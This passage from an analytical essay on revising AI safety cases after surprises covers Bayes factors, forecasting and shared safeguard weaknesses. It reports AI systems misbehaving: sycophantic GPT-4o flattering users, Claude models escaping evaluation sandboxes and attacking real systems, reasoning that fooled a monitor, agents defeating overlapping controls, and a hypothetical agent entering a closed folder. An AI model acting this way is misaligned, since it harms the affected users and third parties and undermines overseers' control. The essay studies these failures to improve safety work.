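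A Bayes factor, by contrast, always compares the developer's theory with a rival. The table uses a rival theory in which the system fails three times per million sessions instead of once.

| Failures in four million sessions | Probability of at least this many at one per million | Bayes factor in favour of three per million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
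| 10 | 0.008 | 20 |
| 12 | 0.0009 | 178 |

Six failures are more than the developer expected, but they still favour its theory over this rival by about four to one. Under the developer's theory, the probability of eight or more failures is only 5%, yet eight failures barely favour the rival. Even the rate that fits eight failures best, two per million, has a Bayes factor of only 4.7 over the developer's theory. A probability of 5% in the middle column therefore does not mean that the developer's theory is 95% likely to be wrong. Gelman and Shalizi warn that such probabilities can drastically overstate the evidence against a theory.

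A Bayes factor can also mislead if the list of rival explanations is incomplete, as the possibility of planted text showed. In an example from Box, an investigator considering three theories is 99.8% sure of one of them, but including an overlooked fourth would reduce that confidence to about 0.1%. A predictive check on the favoured theory could have revealed the problem and perhaps given a clue to the fourth.

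A failed check shows that something is wrong, but not what. Twelve failures might mean that the agent has become less reliable, that customers are giving it harder tasks, or that the monitor has started to record harmless actions as failures. Gelman and Shalizi connect this difficulty with the Quine–Duhem thesis in philosophy, which holds that a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions about the circumstances and the measurements. When a prediction fails, a defender of the theory can always blame one of those assumptions instead.

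The developer can resolve this by finding evidence about each assumption separately. It could rerun the old test tasks on the current agent and have two people independently judge the twelve log entries. It can also look for a pattern in the failures. If sessions longer than an hour make up a tenth of use but account for eight of the twelve failures, the probability of such a concentration by chance is about 3 in a million, so the developer should investigate long sessions first.

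The probability also doesn't show how large the problem is. Gelman and Shalizi observe that almost any theory fails a check given enough data, because no theory is exactly right. If customers ran four billion sessions and the agent failed 4,200 times instead of the 4,000 expected at the limit, the probability would be about 0.0008. That is about as surprising as twelve failures in four million sessions, but the failure rate would be 5% above the limit instead of three times the limit.

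With too little data, a bad theory passes easily, which is why a rebuilt claim needs so many clean sessions.

### Narrow descriptions, long searches and hindsight

Any event looks improbable if it is described in enough detail, such as the folder and the time of day. The developer therefore needs the probability of a class of events that it defined beforehand, such as "any attempt to keep access after a session ends". It can estimate such a probability even for behaviour it has not imagined. For example, if the agent produced three new kinds of unauthorised action last year, the developer might put the probability of at least one new kind in the coming month at 22%, and of three or more at 0.2%.

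The class also needs a scoring rule, because people can count the same behaviour differently. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model to behave badly in many situations after training on a narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which the measured amount of emergent misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same outputs with different judges or thresholds. A developer that changes its judge after an incident can therefore make the same behaviour seem more or less surprising.

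People also forget to account for how much they searched. A one-in-a-million failure is alarming in a test of 100 sessions, but a developer that checks ten million sessions should expect to find about ten. The number of indicators matters too. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before it releases a model. If a developer has 200 independent indicators, the chance that at least one shows a result with a tail probability of 0.0009 or less is about 17%, even when nothing is wrong. Correcting for the number of indicators matters much less if the developer had already named the indicator with the extreme result as the test of a particular claim. The rule for when to stop collecting data also matters, as Box notes, because the check compares the result with others that could have occurred.

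Hindsight distorts estimates of how surprising the behaviour was. After an incident, the developer's staff may remember having expected it, while critics may find it so obvious that only negligence could explain the developer's surprise. Hindsight can also enter the developer's statistics. If the developer sees twelve failures, raises its estimated failure rate to three per million and then uses that rate to calculate the probability of at least twelve failures, it gets 0.54. The failures look unsurprising on this calculation because the developer chose the new rate to fit them.

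Some statisticians object that checking a theory against the data it was fitted to uses the data twice and so rarely detects a problem. Gelman replies, in a talk reproduced in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), that this only means the theory fits one aspect of the data almost automatically. The developer could still use the twelve failures to test whether its revised theory explains why they were concentrated in long sessions. But to find out whether the number of failures was surprising, it has to use the estimate it held before seeing them.

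The best protection against hindsight bias is a dated, written forecast. It should define the event, specify who will judge whether it has occurred and how many sessions the forecast covers, and give probabilities for several possible counts of the event. Developers can then score the forecasts, commonly with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

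Some safety cases have no numerical prediction in their top claim. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose the objective that a system pose no "unacceptable cyber risk", because they thought nobody could yet evaluate numerical limits reliably. To deal with new kinds of attack, they propose monitoring for them after release and following a set procedure to revise the case. Leaving out a numerical limit avoids false precision, but it also means developers can't say whether there were more attacks than the top claim predicted. They could still make forecasts for lower claims, such as how the system will score on a set of hacking tasks.

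### How well people and machines predict AI behaviour

A forecast is useful only if the forecaster has some skill. The evidence suggests that people can roughly predict some AI behaviour with the right method, but that asking an expert or a language model for a probability is not enough.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures too rare to appear in a small test. They took requests for dangerous information, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and estimated the probability that each would produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refused. Much of the risk came from the few requests with the highest probabilities. They fitted a curve to the ten highest and extended it to estimate the highest probability among many more requests. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of those forecasts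 were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer of a problem that its tests missed. It is too rough to show whether a count like the one above is surprising, because a developer that expected four failures with that margin of error would have little reason to be surprised by twelve. The method also assumes that people will make the same kinds of request after release as in the test. It can predict further cases of a known behaviour, but not what the coding agent will do when customers give it a new kind of work.

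*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. A forecaster sees a set of training data and has to predict whether training on it will make a particular model noticeably worse in a particular way, such as more deceptive or more prone to flattery. The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions. Leading language models scored close to chance when asked the questions directly. On a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 51.0%. Models that predicted the effect of training on themselves also did no better than chance.

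Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the problem. One language model searches the data for corrupting patterns, and another rates how consistently and how broadly these push towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combines the ratings with how often that kind of failure occurred in other models and how prone the model was to it before training. On models more capable than any it had learned from, this method was right 69.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.134. Always predicting 22%, the rate at which the failures occurred, would have scored about 0.17, so the improvement was modest.

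The failures in this study were wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for behaviour. The researchers also used their ratings to remove harmful examples from real training data. Models trained on the remaining data usually gave better answers, but did little better in a test of open-ended conversations. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the method would predict how a coding agent behaves over several hours.

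*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller step in the same direction. It found that measurements taken inside a model before narrow training could predict how well the model would score for alignment on particular questions afterwards.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the main results of each of six AI safety experiments were predicted by ten AI models and by three or four researchers, including the person running the experiment. Both groups were often wrong. Six experiments is a small sample, and an experiment's result differs from a deployed system's behaviour, but it would be rash to assume that the people closest to a system can foresee what it will do.

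Experts may be able to tell which of their predictions are unreliable. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences and were right only about 20% of the time. Their accuracy was 80% on questions they considered predictable and 5% on those they considered unpredictable. The AI models lacked this ability to judge their own predictions. If AI developers' staff have it, a safety case should record which forecasts they think are little better than guesses, and rely more on sandboxes and other restrictions where those forecasts matter.

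### The ChatGPT sycophancy rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some of OpenAI's staff had worried about this behaviour before it reached the public. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

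OpenAI's evaluations had generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had not told its testers to look for it and had no test for it in the release process. OpenAI decided not to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

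The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers, but that is easier to see in hindsight. Interconnects notes that odd models are common in AI development and that testers struggle to identify what is wrong with them. If testers had called most earlier updates slightly off and nothing had gone wrong, their unease was weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had raised such concerns before.

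The episode makes it hard to say what "the developer" predicted. The evaluations suggested that the update was fine, but the testers had doubts, and other staff had discussed the problem that later occurred. The safety case should be judged against the forecast the company relied on when it decided to release the update. Otherwise, a large company could nearly always claim that it wasn't surprised, because some employee had foreseen the problem.

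The other forecasts are still worth recording, because they help the company decide whom to trust next time. Suppose a company's tests imply a 1% chance of a serious problem and its testers say 30%. If the board gives the tests 80% of the weight and the testers 20%, the combined forecast is 6.8%. When the problem occurs, the calculation used to compare theories raises the testers' weight to 88%. One event is weak grounds for a permanent change, so the company should also check the testers' record. If they forecast a 30% chance of a serious problem for each of 20 updates, about six of those updates should have had one.

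OpenAI went further and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases on the basis of testers' impressions, even when the A/B tests look good. In April, testers' doubts were not enough to block the update. Without a record of testers' past warnings, though, OpenAI can't tell how many good updates the new policy will also delay.

### Two meanings of "we expected this"

A developer that says it expected an incident may mean that its safety case already covered the behaviour. If the case allows for a thousand attempts a year by the coding agent to exceed its permissions, and the agent makes 900, nothing needs to change.

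But the statement may also mean that people knew about the danger and left it out. OpenAI, for example, had discussed sycophancy, but the discussions had not led to a test that could stop a release. In a safety case, such a danger is a known defeater that nobody wrote down. The developer's staff may learn little about the AI system from such an incident, but the developer still needs to revise the safety case and the process that left their knowledge out of it.

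An expectation can also be too abstract to affect what people do. In an essay on the risks of AI, Joe Carlsmith describes expecting language models to improve quickly and still being shaken when he used a new one. He calls recognising this "noticing your non-confusion", because he already had the information but had not fully acted on it. He compares his reaction to that of soldiers who know before a war that friends will die but don't grasp what this means until it happens.

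Carlsmith also explains a rule that can be used to test a developer's claim. A person's current probability for a theory should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their own probability will double. Suppose the developer says it gave a 30% chance to an incident like the agent's note, and that after seeing the note it thinks deliberate rule-breaking is 50% likely. Then its earlier probability for deliberate rule-breaking should have been at least 15% (30% of 50%). If the safety case said 5%, either the developer did not expect the note as much as it says, or it left that expectation out of the safety case.

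### How the three views use the measure

Under local repair, the developer uses a predictive check to decide when to reopen a claim. Six failures in four million sessions would not be enough to reopen it, but after twelve the developer would start looking for what went wrong. Under graded revision, a failed check is a reason to look for rival theories, but the Bayes factor determines how far confidence should fall. A defender of withdrawal would treat twelve failures as an unanswered defeater, because the developer's theory is wrong somewhere and nobody yet knows where. They would consider a behaviour that no forecast covered even worse, because the safety case contains no argument about it.

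Part of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold. Suppose the developer checks four million sessions every month. If it acts on eight or more failures, a system that exactly meets its limit will cause at least one false alarm in 47% of years, compared with 1% if it waits for twelve. But when the true rate is three times the limit, the developer will catch the problem within a month 91% of the time with a threshold of eight, and only 54% of the time with a threshold of twelve. It can sensibly use both, investigating at eight failures and halting the system at twelve. The lower threshold suits responses that cause little disruption, but the case for halting at eight as well grows stronger the more harm a failure could do.

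Developers could test whether a surprise of a given size justifies more than a repair by publishing their forecasts alongside what happened next. The results would favour local repair if systems usually met their forecasts after a repair, graded revision if later failures were more common after larger Bayes factors, and withdrawal if even mild surprises often came shortly before serious failures. This requires forecasts made before the incidents, and OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode contains no probabilities.

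## Whether a later explanation should restore confidence

After unexpected behaviour, a developer usually finds an apparent cause and wants to resume deployment. On the local-repair view, this is reasonable, because a developer that knows why its monitor missed actions in long sessions can fix the monitor and has no particular reason to keep doubting the rest of the safety case. Defenders of graded revision and of withdrawal point out that an explanation written after the event will fit that event regardless, so they ask what other cases the developer has tested it on.

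Explanations are easy to find after the fact. Suppose that, some weeks after the coding agent left its note about the closed folder, an engineer finds that the customer's project documents ask programmers to write handover notes for whoever works on the code next. The agent may only have been following that custom, which is a plausible explanation and suggests an easy fix. But the engineer had searched thousands of files for something that would explain a note, and a search like that nearly always turns something up. Even if the custom explains the note, it doesn't explain why the agent had worked out how to get into the folder.

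### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit known facts, and prediction when the theory comes first. In *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober ask why prediction should count for more. In their example, one scientist, Penny, builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while another, Annie, builds hers after seeing all of it. Both theories fit all the data, yet most people would trust Penny's more.

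Hitchcock and Sober explain this by overfitting. Any set of measurements contains accidents as well as patterns that will recur. A curve with enough adjustable quantities can pass through every point, but it then follows the accidents too and predicts new points less well. If Penny had overfitted the first part of the data, she would probably have got the rest wrong, so her success is evidence that she didn't, while Annie's good fit provides no such evidence.

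Annie can guard against overfitting in other ways, such as by using a criterion devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It scores a theory by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the theory's best-fitting version gives to the data, and subtracting one for each adjustable quantity. An extra quantity is worth including only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. If Annie can show that she applied such a penalty, Penny loses most of her advantage. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it does nothing to prevent overfitting.

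John Maynard Keynes took the opposing view in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), arguing that it doesn't matter in itself whether somebody proposed a theory before or after examining the evidence for it. If two engineers reach the same explanation of the note, one by foresight and the other by searching the files, the explanation can hardly be true for one and false for the other.

In astronomy, some explanations devised after an anomaly was observed have held up and others have failed. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that place in 1846. He later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but astronomers searched for decades without finding the planet. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the anomaly in 1915, more than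 fifty years after Le Verrier reported it. Physicists still took this as strong support for the theory, because it contained nothing Einstein could adjust to get the right answer.

An explanation that comes late can be excellent, but a wrong one can look just as good on paper. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers found Neptune. He later explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, with equally convincing calculations, but the planet he proposed doesn't exist. A reviewer of a safety case seldom knows how many explanations the developer's staff tried and dropped before they settled on one. Without that record, a successful new prediction from the explanation is the best sign that they didn't tailor it to the incident.

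### Giving a new theory credit for an old event

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a related problem in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), with Mercury as his main example. Once people know that an event has happened, its probability is 1, and it is also 1 under any theory. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(theory given event) = P(theory) × 1 ÷ 1 = P(theory)

A known event could therefore never support a new theory, which is absurd, since Mercury's orbit did support Einstein's.

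The usual reply is to ask how probable the event would have seemed to someone who didn't yet know about it. The developer can easily answer this for the theory it held before the note appeared, if it wrote down its forecasts. Nobody held the new theory then, so the developer has to estimate what it would have forecast using that theory, and people who have just built a theory to explain a note tend to think the theory made the note very likely.

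The developer also has to avoid counting the note twice. The 84% figure already includes the note's effect. If staff then raise that figure because the theory of deliberate rule-breaking explains the note so well, they arrive at 99.8% with no new evidence.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a way to judge explanations of what a neural network does when a full proof isn't feasible. Jacob Hilton's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes the method, which counts an explanation's assumptions against it. The method adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the data once somebody accepts the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

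Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1 ÷ *p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and an event with a probability of one in eight carries three. Here is the calculation for the coding agent's note, with the probabilities used earlier and one extra theory:

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise left in the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
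| The agent misreads instructions (95% before the note) | 0.1 bits | 10.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| The agent breaks rules deliberately (5%) | 4.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 7.6 bits |
| The agent breaks rules deliberately, and always leaves a note under three special conditions | 13.3 bits | 0 bits | 13.3 bits |

The second explanation beats the first by 2.4 bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the second explanation, the same as Bayes' theorem gave.

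The third explanation fits the note perfectly but is the worst of the three. Suppose its conditions are that the project is more than a year old, the customer has restarted the session, and the task has a deadline. If the developer picked each condition from a list of eight that had seemed equally likely to matter, each adds three bits. Together they add nine bits and remove only 3.3. A three-bit assumption has to make the data at least eight times as probable to justify including it. This is a form of Akaike's penalty, though much harsher here.

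The third explanation could still turn out to be right. Suppose that, under the simpler theory of deliberate rule-breaking, the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving a note the next time the three conditions occur together. If it does leave one, the simpler theory's total rises by 6.6 bits to 14.3. The detailed theory's total stays at 13.3, so this one successful forecast is enough to make up for its three assumptions and put it ahead.

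The weak point of the calculation is deciding how much each assumption should count against an explanation. ARC had in mind networks whose numbers can all be inspected. For an explanation in ordinary English, nobody has an agreed list of eight conditions, and a developer that likes its explanation will find its assumptions natural and give them small penalties. The calculation is most useful for comparing explanations roughly, or for making staff write down each assumption they added after seeing the incident.

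### Anthropic's changing account of its evaluation incidents

Anthropic explained the break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, within a week of discovering them, and gave a different explanation in September. In the first explanation, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Because the instructions described a test without internet access, Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to conclude that the real systems they reached were part of a simulation.

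Some facts in the July post already fitted this explanation poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing its malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest model, an internal one, stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

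A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment failures in addition to the operational one. It stressed that the test setup had contributed and that several questions remained open. In September, Anthropic withdrew the July interpretation. It now said that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify their actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

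Most of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers took the recorded session, edited what the model saw at some point, reran the model from there many times and counted how often it took the same action. This tests the July explanation directly. If the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated, clearer signs that the systems were real should have made them stop.

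Signs that its target was real mostly didn't stop Mythos 5 from acting outside its sandbox. Anthropic resampled from the point at which the model was about to commit to publishing its package. Adding signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. When a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

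Opus 4.7 responded to cues about permission rather than to further evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company's site in about 69% of unedited runs, and in about 67% when researchers added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. A banner on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading that changed nothing. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model had correctly identified the company as real but wrongly acted as though it had permission.

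The internal model's good behaviour in July looks less reassuring after the same test. When researchers resampled it from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and in none when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. The name therefore had some effect, but the hopeful pattern in the July post rested partly on one lucky run. In another test, researchers gave the model a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty. It then gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target, which suggests that the lack of such an option was part of the cause.

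Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Fresh copies of the model, shown each result from the session on its own, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%. The gap probably overstates the bias, because researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether the results were real, while the original didn't discuss this in 27% of cases. But in 72% of cases, it had described the results as part of the simulation.

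The July explanation was wrong for Opus 4.7, incomplete for Mythos 5 and partly right for the internal model. A developer that relied on it would have sealed the network without changing its beliefs about how Claude treats real systems.

A model's account of itself can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, over the Mythos 5 session, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

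### How far the September explanation goes

Anthropic's definition of recklessness comes close to simply describing what the models did. It can explain their behaviour only if it also applies to situations other than the ones that suggested it, so Anthropic built new simulated tasks and ran several models on them. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In ordinary programming and data tasks that the model couldn't finish without going outside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

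These results support the idea that Mythos 5 had a general tendency which its successors share to a smaller degree. They also cast some doubt on Anthropic's belief that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, although the tasks were designed to be impossible and a program was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also cautions that the models in these tests said, correctly, that they were in a simulation. An agent that does harm only when it correctly believes nothing is real is less worrying than one that deceives itself into believing this.

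The measurements of biased reasoning fit the explanation less well. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both averaged about 4.5 or more. If biased reasoning were the main cause of harmful actions, the two Opus models should have done worse than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but they took severely harmful actions less often, in 21% and 22% of runs. Mythos 5's greater skill or persistence may account for the difference. Either way, a developer couldn't use the bias score alone to predict which model will do harm.

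Anthropic knows even less about where the tendency came from. In August it tested whether flawed training tasks, which reward a model for cheating, were partly to blame. It trained a model on 80 such tasks, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. This shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. In September, researchers searched the records of Mythos 5's training and found mild forms of biased reasoning that did not become more common as training went on. They identified no single root cause.

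The most informative comparison was between two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training. One was then trained on a wider range of tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, and it averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. Because the two versions started from the same point, the comparison is good evidence that this training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the missing tasks caused the incidents.

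The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action is not enough to show misalignment, because the model may have had benign reasons for it. It reports that when researchers have looked further into worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. In Anthropic's inquiry, however, further investigation made the explanation more alarming. A developer that restores confidence after a benign first explanation, without testing it, is relying on the general record of benign findings.

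### What a root-cause inquiry would need to establish

In July 2026 METR published a proposal for investigating AI systems after incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks an inquiry should answer two sets of questions.

One set of questions concerns the behaviour itself. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were running and how the agent's reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies worked together, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. Reading logs can't answer the last question, because it requires a forecast.

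The other set concerns the cause. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to training runs that rewarded it, find out whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR would like them to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain the model without part of its training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's two versions of Mythos 5 come close to such a test.

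All this could take weeks or months, so METR accepts that a narrower inquiry may have to provide the basic facts first. Its own work on the Hugging Face attack was one such inquiry. According to the report, which beSpacific (2026) reproduced, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. The work did not cover earlier incidents in training. An inquiry with those limits can correct a developer's account of what its agents did, but can hardly show where the behaviour came from. A developer shouldn't treat the completion of such an inquiry, whoever conducts it, as proof that the cause has been found.

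### Testing an explanation by what it rules out

An explanation deserves trust if it correctly predicts where the behaviour will and won't recur, in cases not used to develop it. Predicting where the behaviour won't recur matters just as much as predicting where it will. If the coding agent's developer says only that "long, complicated tasks" cause trouble, almost any later incident will seem to confirm the explanation.

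Suppose the developer has two explanations for the agent's interest in the closed folder. The agent may have misread a vaguely worded notice, or it may break rules when they stand in the way of a task. The developer writes down, before testing, how often each explanation implies that the agent will try to enter a closed folder:

| Test sessions | If it misreads notices | If it breaks rules deliberately |
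|---|---|---|
| Vague notice, task needs the folder | 30% | 30% |
| Plain notice, task needs the folder | 1% | 30% |
| Vague notice, task doesn't need the folder | 10% | 1% |

The top row recreates the original incident. Both explanations predict the same result there, so repeating that test would not show which is right. Replaying old cases, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, can show whether a safeguard catches a known behaviour, but it can distinguish between explanations only if someone changes the feature on which they differ.

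The developer runs 20 sessions with a plain notice and a task that needs the folder. If the agent misreads notices, it has an 82% chance of making no attempt in any of them. If it breaks rules deliberately, the chance is about 1 in 1,250. The agent makes no attempt in any session, so the Bayes factor in favour of misreading is about 1,000, and the probability of deliberate rule-breaking drops from 84% to about 0.5%. This restores nearly all the lost confidence. With the earlier figures for harm, the risk of serious harm falls to about 6 in a million a year, well inside the board's limit of 1 in 10,000.

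The Bayes factor of about 1,000 assumes that an agent that breaks rules would also have broken them in the test. If there is a 20% chance that such an agent would recognise the test and behave perfectly throughout, the factor falls to 4. The probability of deliberate rule-breaking is then still 56%, more than five times the board's limit. More sessions of the same kind would barely help, because the remaining doubt is whether the test could have caught the agent at all. The developer would do better to look at closely monitored customer sessions in which a plain notice happened to stand in the agent's way.

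If the agent had tried to enter the folder in 6 of the 20 sessions, it would almost certainly have been breaking the rule deliberately. The developer would then have understood its agent better than before the note, but had much less reason to trust it. A confirmed cause is a reason to resume only if it shows that the risk is within the limit or points to a safeguard that would bring it there.

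## How far one failed claim weakens the others

A developer that knows why one claim failed still has to work out which other claims the same cause could affect. The failure can cast doubt on another claim if both rely on the same evidence, if the safeguards they describe share a weakness, or if the same people produced both claims using the same methods.

Shared evidence is usually the easiest link between claims to trace. Suppose the coding agent's developer used one program to detect unauthorised actions in its logs, both to count the 12 attempts in 200,000 test tasks and to select the 2,000 recorded actions for testing the monitor. Staff then discover that the program detects only half of all unauthorised actions. The agent probably made about 24 attempts, or 1.2 in 10,000 tasks, which is slightly over the limit in the permission claim.

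The monitor's test is weakened more, because it contained only actions that were easy to recognise. If the monitor misses 0.6% of those and 20% of the others, its overall miss rate is about 10%. With the sandbox claim unchanged, the rate of unstopped actions is then about twelve times the limit in the top claim. A developer that corrected only the permission claim would have calculated that the rate was 20% above the limit.

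### Two safeguards with one weakness

According to the safety case, the sandbox and the monitor each fail once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. But suppose both safeguards use the same list of folders that a customer has closed to the agent. If the list is out of date and omits a closed folder, the sandbox lets the agent into that folder and the monitor raises no alert.

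Reliability engineers describe this situation with a beta factor, the share of each safeguard's failures that comes from a common cause. If each safeguard fails at a rate *p* and the beta factor is β, then:

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

Here β*p* is the rate of common-cause failures, which defeat both safeguards at once. The squared term is the rate at which the safeguards fail together by coincidence. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the sum is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108.

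| What is true of the safeguards | Sandbox fails | Monitor fails | Both fail | Compared with the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 | the same |
| Monitor is five times worse, failures still independent | 1% | 5% | 0.0005 | 5 times |
| A tenth of failures are shared | 1% | 1% | 0.00108 | 11 times |
| Half of failures are shared | 1% | 1% | 0.00503 | 50 times |

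Discovering the shared list should therefore worry the developer more than discovering that the monitor misses five times as many actions as expected. The agent makes up to a thousand unauthorised attempts a year, so the developer should expect about one unstopped action a year if a tenth of failures are shared and five if half are, instead of one every ten years. Without shared failures, the monitor would have to miss nearly 11% of actions to let through as many as it would if a tenth of failures were shared.

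A shared weakness is also harder to notice, because indicators that track each safeguard separately look normal. A developer can easily have good evidence for both failure rates but almost none that the failures are independent, which it needs before multiplying the rates. To check for a shared weakness, the developer has to test the monitor on actions that have got past the sandbox, and its security testers produced only three of those in 1,000 attempts. If a tenth of failures are shared, the monitor misses 10.8% of such actions. To rule that out with 95% confidence, the developer would have to see the monitor catch 27 in a row, which would take about 9,000 attempts. Confirming the 1% miss rate in the monitor claim would take about 300 such actions, or about 100,000 attempts.

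Adding safeguards doesn't help much if they share a weakness. A third safeguard that consults the same list would lower the joint failure rate only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Removing the shared weakness would lower it to 0.00008 with only two safeguards.

The formula treats failures as accidents, but an agent trying to finish its task may search for circumstances in which both safeguards fail. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. Agents can also share what they find, so one agent's discovery may defeat the safeguards around many others. OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

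### Trust in the methods and the people

An error can also lower trust in claims that share no evidence or safeguards with the one that failed. Suppose a board is 90% sure that its safety team works carefully. Each claim has a 2% chance of being seriously wrong if the team is careful, and a 30% chance if it is careless. Before any failure, the chance that a given claim is seriously wrong is 4.8%. After the board finds one such claim, the probability that the team is careless rises from 10% to 63%, and the chance that any other claim is seriously wrong rises to about 20%.

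Repairing the bad claim does not lower that 20% probability of carelessness. The board can lower it by having other claims checked, but about eight would have to prove sound to bring it back down to 10%. Anthropic reasoned similarly in August, when a gap in its safeguards for contractors made it expect gaps elsewhere.

Mistakes of method also tend to bias several figures in the same direction. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each have a measured failure rate of 1%, and there is a 10% chance that the developer's tests understate a safeguard's failure rate tenfold. The expected failure rate of each safeguard is then 1.9%. If the sandbox test and the monitor test are wrong independently, the expected rate at which both safeguards fail is 0.019², or about 0.00036. If a single mistake affects both tests, the rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00109, about three times as high.

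### OpenAI's missed warnings

A few days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried a local repair that failed. On 5 and 6 July, staff fixed weaknesses they had found in an internal service and revoked the agents' access to it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different weakness.

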